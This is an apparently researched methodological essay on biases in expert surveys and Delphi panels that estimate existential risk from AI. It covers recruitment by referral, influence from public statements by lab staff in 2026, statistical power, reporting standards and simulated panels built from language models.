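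Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers can look for changes between rounds. But everyone who took part in the later rounds could see the feedback, so there is no comparison group to separate its influence from other causes. A change between September and November could also come from second thoughts, from news about AI, or from the loss of the 58 experts (21%) who did not complete all three rounds. If those 58 gave estimates 10 points lower than the others did, the average of those who stayed would be about two points too high, even if nobody changed their mind.

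### A survey of people who had received memos

Participants can also see one another's views before a survey begins. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

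Attendees had also written memos for one another. One critic argued online that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and had put memos by prominent members of that group on the reading list. He said they had then polled the attendees and presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. His main example was the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power, which several widely read memos had promoted as a priority. In the survey, 43 of the 59 respondents (73%) wanted more resources to go toward preventing it.

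An organiser agreed that some people had answered after reading the memos and the agenda, but thought the critic exaggerated the effect. The organisers had highlighted certain memos only at the start and had soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Many attendees would have thought about these questions long before the meeting. The organiser also thought many had probably completed the survey before engaging with the memos, though he did not have full data.

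The memos more plausibly explain the answers on resources than the 25% median. The critic complained that the memos promoted a priority, but he did not accuse them of promoting a probability. Respondents even leaned slightly toward spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over. If some respondents counted rule by a small human group as disempowerment, memos about that danger could have raised their risk estimates, but this is speculation.

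Recruitment probably had a much larger effect on the 25%. Most attendees had chosen to work on existential risk well before February, and people who consider the risk negligible rarely do. The organisers said the sample probably leans toward people who already think these risks deserve dedicated attention. They also noted that publishing only the answers of those who consented adds bias.

### Eight weeks of argument

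If a few memos could change experts' estimates of AI risk, two months of argument should change them more. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other members of the effective altruism community.

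The two groups read background material, wrote forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well.

| Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
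|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but only by about 8% on the log-odds scale. Even this narrowing may not have come from argument. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the growing attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The medians might also have moved closer without any discussion, because some people selected for extreme answers were at the extreme of their own range that day and will give a milder answer when asked again.

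This result agrees with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which months of debate also changed few people's minds. It suggests that a Delphi summary will not easily sway an expert with a settled view on AI risk. But Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who strongly disagreed, and most experts on a typical panel will have thought about the question for far less than 31 hours.

Experts may respond more to people on their own side. When participants considered which future events would change their estimates, one of the most informative for each group was whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues say this could be because people defer to their social or intellectual peers (normative influence) or because they assume that trusted colleagues must have learned something important (informational influence). They think the second explanation is more likely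 here.

Anonymous feedback weakens normative influence because nobody can see who gave in. It weakens informational influence much less, since a histogram still shows what the group thinks. If the panel was recruited by referral, many of its members will also trust one another as colleagues. A summary of their answers could then move them more than the same summary from a panel of strangers or opponents.

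### Public figures as an interim summary

Experts now see their colleagues' risk estimates in the news, with no researcher deciding what to show them or when. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report that two of his former colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science research, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

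Coxon's post had over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke up too, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes Coxon's warning as the prompt. On 10 September, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

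A reader who counts these statements as separate judgments may count the same evidence several times. Three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The speakers may have seen the same evidence. People inside AI companies see models before the public does, and VandeHei and Allen write that dozens of insiders had sounded increasingly worried to them over several months. If the speakers were reacting to the same evidence, their warnings are informative, but less so than the same number of independent discoveries would be.

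The speakers may also have influenced one another. Hubinger was replying directly to Coxon, so Coxon's post clearly affected when Hubinger spoke. The reply is weaker evidence that Coxon affected his estimate, because the passage Hubinger endorsed contained no percentage. Some similar figures were also circulating before September. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner 2026) includes an earlier estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had given 10% to 20% on CNN in August and called such numbers "a wild guess".

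Or the speakers may have held these views for years and only now felt able to state them. Coxon supports this explanation, writing that executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press but express fear in private. Yet several researchers had resigned from AI companies in earlier years with similar public warnings, mostly aimed at OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). The difference this time was that current Anthropic employees agreed in public. Critics say the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them.

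None of this shows how common such views are inside the companies, because people who agree with a colleague's alarming post may be more likely to reply than people who disagree.

The figures also lose their definitions as they spread. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano gave roughly the same number as Hubinger in November, but for a takeover within one year. A constant yearly risk of 10% would compound to 65% over a decade, while a 10% risk over a decade is only about 1% a year. The events also differ, because people could survive a takeover. Scribner's article about extinction included a chart of results from the MIT-led panel, which counted a financial loss of 100 billion dollars as a "catastrophe".

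Many experts who answer surveys after September will have 10% in mind. If each member of a group with the same views as Grace and colleagues' respondents moved a quarter of the way toward that figure, the group's median estimate for extinction would rise from 5% to about 6.3%, and its mean would fall from 16.2% to about 14.7%.

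## Which safeguards should an AI expert survey use?

Survey organisers can control whom they invite, what experts see before answering, and when anyone sees the panel's results, but not which published risk estimates experts have already seen. If a team can use only two safeguards, it should draw most of its sample from a list and collect every private estimate before the experts have any contact with one another.

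AI surveys can borrow written guidance from other fields. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) covers recruitment, questioning and record-keeping in its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014). Hemming and colleagues wrote a guide for conservation scientists on using the IDEA protocol, and Roger Cooke developed a method for scoring experts at Delft University of Technology. Few researchers have tested these procedures on AI experts, so the support ratings in the tables below are judgements based mostly on evidence from other groups.

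### Recruiting the experts

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Cost | Support | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the population | Vague rules that leave out sceptics | A few days' work | Strong | Disputes about who counts as an expert |
| Draw most of the sample from a list | Recruitment bias | Finding addresses, paying respondents | Strong | Refusals, and experts on no list |
| Choose seeds from opposed camps | Early recruits who all share one view | A few more invitations | Moderate | Unknown sizes of the camps |
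| Cap referrals at two or three per person | One person's contacts filling the panel | Chains may die out sooner | Moderate | Similarity between recruiter and recruit |
| Record who referred whom | Overstated precision | Weaker anonymity | Moderate | Groups that no chain reached |
| Ask for degree | Too many well-connected experts | One question | Mixed | Miscounted contacts, biased seeds |
| Report results by channel | Several samples presented as one | Almost nothing | Strong | Noisy comparisons when a channel is small |

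A good definition of "expert" lets a stranger decide whether a given person qualifies. A stranger could apply "published at one of these six conferences in 2025 or 2026, or does research at one of these eight companies", but not "experts on AI risk". EFSA recommends a profile matrix, a grid with the kinds of knowledge a study needs as rows and countries and types of employer as columns. Empty cells show where to look for more people. For an AI survey, the rows could be machine learning, security and forecasting, and the columns could be companies, universities and governments.

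Organisers have little reason to invite only famous experts. EFSA counts job title, confidence, media presence and the employer's reputation as bad indicators of expertise. Hemming and colleagues add that publications and peer recommendations help to find candidates but predict very poorly who will judge well.

A list sample doesn't need to be huge. AI Impacts puts the cost of paying its respondents at about $100,000, or $50 each for some 2,000 people. A team that wrote to 2,000 randomly chosen authors and got the same 15% response rate would have 300 answers for $15,000. Its results would be less precise but no more biased.

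Referral is still useful for reaching company staff who appear on no list. EFSA accepts it only alongside other methods, because it usually stays within a single network. It also warns that participants who help with recruitment may bring in cronies or build voting blocs. EFSA suggests asking for "counter-experts", people known to hold views opposed to those of the experts already approached. This works well for choosing seeds, but asking every participant for counter-experts would overcorrect for homophily. Later participants should list eligible colleagues regardless of their views, and the organisers should draw two or three of those names at random.

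Degree weights can make an estimate worse, as they often did in the Ugandan field test of respondent-driven sampling. A careful team would publish the unweighted average alongside the weighted one and treat a large gap between them as a warning.

Reporting results by recruitment channel also lets readers correct for groups that are overrepresented in the sample, which they cannot do from a pooled figure alone. Suppose 80 respondents from a list give a mean risk of 12%, and 20 company researchers recruited by referral give 20%. The pooled mean is 13.6%. If company researchers make up a tenth of the population, weighting the two groups by their share of the population gives 12.8%.

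This safeguard is less useful in small surveys. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 470 researchers to rate research areas in AI reliability and security, then approached 45 more to fill gaps in coverage. They recruited mainly researchers who had written relevant papers, and added names from consultations with experts. About 10% of those invited took part. At that rate, the 45 late invitations would bring in four or five people, too few for a useful comparison.

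### Collecting the answers

| Measure | Fault it addresses | Cost | Support | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a private estimate before any contact | Copying within the panel | One extra form | Strong | Figures seen in the news |
| Randomise interview order | A prominent seed always speaking first | Awkward scheduling | Moderate | The first speaker's weight in a single panel |
| Fix the script | Questions that change between interviews | Fewer improvements along the way | Moderate | A question that was bad from the start |
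| Keep interviewers blind to earlier numbers | Leading questions, selective note-taking | A second person to handle the data | Moderate | Arguments carried between interviews |
| Vary question order and format at random | Results that depend on one wording | Fewer answers per version | Strong, including tests on AI researchers | Uncertainty about which version is best |
| Ask which published estimates the expert has seen | Unmeasured outside influence | About a minute | Weak | Faulty memory |

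The simplest way to protect private estimates is to collect them all on a written form before the first interview. The interviewer then cannot carry anything over from an earlier conversation, and no expert can hear about another's interview before answering. Interview order and blind interviewers still matter for anything the experts say or revise later. A written form also needs careful testing, because nobody is present to explain the question.

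EFSA recommends a pilot with three to five people who did not help write the survey. AI Impacts asks test respondents to think aloud as they answer, which shows how they understand each question. *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement* includes a dry run in which two experienced people look for ambiguities. If someone finds a serious fault after the survey has started, the organisers should ask everyone the corrected question and keep both sets of answers.

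Hemming and colleagues ask participants not to discuss the study with one another before the group discussion, though they may consult anyone else. They also withhold background data until everyone has given a first estimate, because experts may anchor even on irrelevant numbers. An AI survey should therefore leave earlier results, and links to them, out of its invitation. AI Impacts includes such links but says that the linked documents do not emphasize extinction risk.

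The question about published estimates should come last, because asking it earlier would remind experts of the figures before they give their own. Even then, its results are hard to interpret. If experts who remember a 10% estimate give higher answers, the estimate may have influenced them, or they may have noticed it because they were already worried.

A team that wants a forecast can add calibration questions, whose answers will soon be known, such as the best score on a given benchmark next March. Cooke calls these seed variables, a term unrelated to the seeds of a referral chain. Nearly all of the 45 expert panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed used them. The analyst scores each expert's accuracy and informativeness and gives better performers more weight. Researchers then test the weighted combination against a plain average on the same questions (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019).

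Performance weights don't suit a census, because they replace the population's average view with that of its best scorers. Skill at predicting benchmarks also may not carry over to predicting human extinction. EFSA notes that people learn to make good judgements when they receive regular, rapid and reliable feedback, but nobody has received such feedback about extinction.

### Showing a summary and testing its effect

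Organisers who want experts to learn from one another should show a summary of answers only after each expert has given a private estimate, withhold it from a randomly chosen group, and publish both rounds. Publishing both rounds takes little effort. Running a second round takes longer, since EFSA allows five to ten weeks for each one, though later rounds may be quicker to prepare. Comparison with the random group gives good evidence of how far the summary moved answers, but cannot show whether they moved closer to the truth about extinction.

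An example from Hemming and colleagues shows why both rounds matter. Experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on an Australian reef. In the first round, one expert gave a very high figure while all the others said 0.50 or less, so the mean was 10.16. After discussion, three of them revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14. The discussion improved the mean estimate, but someone who saw only the second round would not know how far apart the experts had started.

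In the test, both groups answer twice, but only one sees the summary in between. The other group's two sets of answers show how much answers change because of second thoughts or news. Organisers can show that group the summary after its second answer so that its members can learn from it too.

To work out the sample size, first convert each answer to log-odds. Suppose each group has n experts and the quantity being compared has a standard deviation of s. The smallest average difference that the test has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is

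(1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n).

With 100 experts per group and an assumed s of 2, the detectable difference in log-odds is 0.79. An answer of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and adding 0.79 gives −2.15, or about 10%. A comparison of final answers could therefore detect a shift from 5% to about 10%, but would probably miss a smaller one.

Published results suggest that a standard deviation of 2 is too low. If the log-odds of experts' answers follow a bell curve centred on 5%, a standard deviation of 2.4 gives a mean of 16% and a spread of 23 percentage points, almost exactly what Grace and colleagues found for extinction. The curve is only an approximation, since it puts 38% of answers at 10% or higher, compared with 47% in their survey. With 2.4 in the formula, the smallest detectable shift is from 5% to 12%.

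Comparing each expert's change between rounds is far more sensitive, because answers vary more between experts than they do for the same expert over time. The next table shows how high the average would have to rise from 5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

| What the test compares | Standard deviation (log-odds) | 50 per group | 100 per group | 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
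| Final answers | 2.4 | 17% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Final answers | 2.0 | 14% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| Changes between rounds | 1.0 | 8.4% | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| Changes between rounds | 0.5 | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.7% |

The standard deviation of the changes is still an assumption. Saeri and colleagues' public data could give a rough value, but only for people who could see feedback. The lower value of 0.5 may be too low for the group that sees the summary, because if everyone in that group moved a quarter of the way toward a single figure, that movement alone would give the changes a standard deviation of 0.6.

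A realistic effect could be small. If the summary shows a mean of 16.2% and experts move a quarter of the way toward it in log-odds, someone who started at 5% would answer 6.8%. With 100 people per group, comparing final answers would very likely fail to detect this effect, but comparing how much people changed their answers might detect it.

If the summary shows the median, the average may barely move even if every expert moves toward the median. The analyst should therefore also measure how far each expert moved from their private estimate toward the summary, as a share of the gap, and compare the two groups. With 100 experts per group, a spread of 2.4 and random changes of 0.5, this would detect an average move of about 8% of the gap. Human experts can move much further. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reanalysed SaferAI's cybersecurity study of ransomware attacks and found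 that, on its measure, disagreement within the panel fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. SaferAI's study had no group without feedback, so some of the fall may have come from experts reconsidering on their own.

Before the data arrive, the organisers must choose the number that will replace any answer of 0% and should ask participants not to share the summary. Sharing it would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

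### What to report

EFSA asks for a full record of a Delphi study, including the invitation, every questionnaire, and the raw responses and analysis from each round. Public opinion researchers have similar rules. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose the question wording, the population, the recruitment method, the dates and the sponsor. An AI risk survey should publish at least:

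- the definition of the population, and the list or lists behind the sample
- the number of people invited, starting and finishing, for each recruitment channel
- the exact wording of every version of a question, with separate results
- everything respondents saw before they answered, including the invitation
- the date of each answer, or at least the week
- the full distribution of private and final estimates, with both mean and median
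- the assumptions behind any confidence interval, including how it allows for related answers

The date of each answer matters more than it used to, because it would let readers separate answers given before Jacob Coxon's post of 8 September 2026 from those given after it. They can't do this if a report gives only "autumn 2026".

### Where the safeguards conflict

Recording who referred whom weakens anonymity. If a data file shows that someone at a small company referred two colleagues and put the risk at 60%, the company may be able to identify all three. Hemming and colleagues give each expert a codename, which protects the answers within the panel but does little to disguise a referral chain. It is safer for one person outside the research team to hold the key linking names to codes and destroy it after the analysis. The public file can leave out the links and give results only for groups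 of, say, ten or more. Outside researchers then can't rerun the referral analysis, so the team should publish the design effect it calculated.

Running a survey in two rounds reduces the conflict between keeping experts' answers independent and letting experts learn from each other. The private estimates from the first round can show what experts individually believe, and the revised estimates from the second can serve as the forecast. If a report gives a single number without saying which round it comes from, readers can't tell which of these it represents.

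Each extra question may also lead some respondents to drop out. O'Brien and colleagues asked about 105 research areas and let people rate only those they knew. The average respondent rated about five. This reduced the burden on respondents, but only three people rated the area that ranked highest for importance. AI Impacts assigns most of its questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. Random assignment is better for questions that every expert can answer, because it avoids self-selection. Hemming and colleagues advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions a day in face-to-face work.

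Some experts also drop out before the second round, and if more leave one group than the other, the comparison is no longer fair. A team can avoid most of this dropout by running both rounds in one sitting. It would collect the first 50 private estimates, write one fixed summary of them, and show it to a random half of later respondents immediately after they give their own private estimates. The first 50 respondents are left out of the test, and those who see the summary have only minutes to consider it, so the results may differ from those of a slower Delphi study.

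### Can language models replace the panel?

Simulated panels look attractive because human experts are scarce and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz gave language models expert personas, such as a malware analyst or a security compliance officer, and ran them through a Delphi process. Another model summarised the answers between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first checked the method on questions with known answers. They showed the simulated experts how often various AI agents had succeeded at cybersecurity tasks and asked them to estimate a withheld result. The average error for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Hiding the names of the agents and benchmarks removed most of the accuracy, so the models were using prior knowledge and not merely averaging the numbers they were given.

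The simulated panels' answers were also close to those of some human panels. On questions about AI-assisted malware, GPT-5.1's answers differed from one human panel's by an average of 5 points, but a second human panel differed from the first by 16.6 points on the same questions. Because the human panels disagreed this much, matching one of them is weak evidence that a simulated panel is accurate.

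A simulated panel avoids several faults of human panels. It has no referral chain and no fatigue, and a researcher can put each question in a fresh conversation so that no earlier answer affects it. Simulation is also useful for testing a questionnaire, because rerunning a study costs little. In the ransomware study, for example, most of the simulated experts started from a lower figure than intended. Their written reasoning showed that they had multiplied the share of victims who pay by the average payment, both of which were in the briefing. A clearer question removed most of the gap between their answers and the human panel's.

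Other faults remain, and some get worse. Different personas on the same model gave first answers 2.4 points apart on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the personas were given a summary, the gap between them shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas given the same summary are therefore close to one respondent counted five times. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the spread of answers understates the uncertainty, and recommend looking at first-round answers and differences between models instead.

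The models have also learned from text that may include published risk estimates, so they cannot give the kind of private estimate a census needs. Their developers' training choices may affect their answers about AI risk. Models newer than those in the study may predict benchmarks better, but they would still have both problems.

Accuracy on cybersecurity benchmarks is weak evidence of accuracy on extinction by 2100. The simulated panels diverged most from human ones on distant and open-ended questions. In a repeat of a study on sea-level rise, the two models' median estimates for 2300 under strong warming differed by a factor of 2.6. Some participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that simulated experts lack validation, but there was also strong interest in finding out whether they could replace human ones.

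For now, a survey team could use models to find ambiguous questions and to draft summaries that a person checks. It should report any simulated estimates separately and leave them out of the expert average. It should also ask human respondents whether they consulted a model, since 50 experts who ask the same chatbot may all give nearly the same answer.

### A minimum version for 20 interviews

Lighter procedures have a place in official practice. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, report that EFSA's courses teach a semi-formal method alongside the three full ones. Twenty people is also a respectable panel for a forecast. Hemming and colleagues recommend 10 to 20, and EFSA sets a minimum of five. A team with that budget could work as follows:

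1. Write down who counts as an expert and define the outcome and its deadline. Test the question on three people who will not take part.
2. Recruit 15 experts at random from a list. If 14% accept, as in Field and colleagues' study, this takes about 107 invitations.
3. Fill the other five places by referral with people whom no list covers. Start from two seeds who disagree about the risk, and accept no more than two recruits from any one person.
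4. Send all 20 the same short form, and wait for every private estimate before the first interview.
5. Interview them in random order from a fixed script. If possible, split the interviews between two people who have not seen the forms.
6. At the end of each interview, ask which published estimates the expert remembers and, for those who came by referral, how many eligible colleagues they know.
7. Publish the 20 private estimates in order of size, without names, along with the wording, the dates and the number of people invited. Give the results for the 15 and the five separately, but only as ranges if an individual might be recognisable.

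The safeguards mainly add a few days of preparation and the wait for late forms. The team should leave out the summary round. With ten people per group, comparing final answers could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if answers rose to about 56%. Comparing changes in answers would still require a rise to about 9%, even with the optimistic standard deviation of 0.5.

The team should also avoid reporting a precise average. If all 20 experts had been chosen at random and none had refused, the range from the sixth-lowest to the sixth-highest answer would contain the population's median about 96% of the time. For answers as varied as those in Grace and colleagues' survey, that range could easily run from 1% to 20%. Refusals and the five referred experts add uncertainty that the team cannot calculate from the 20 answers.
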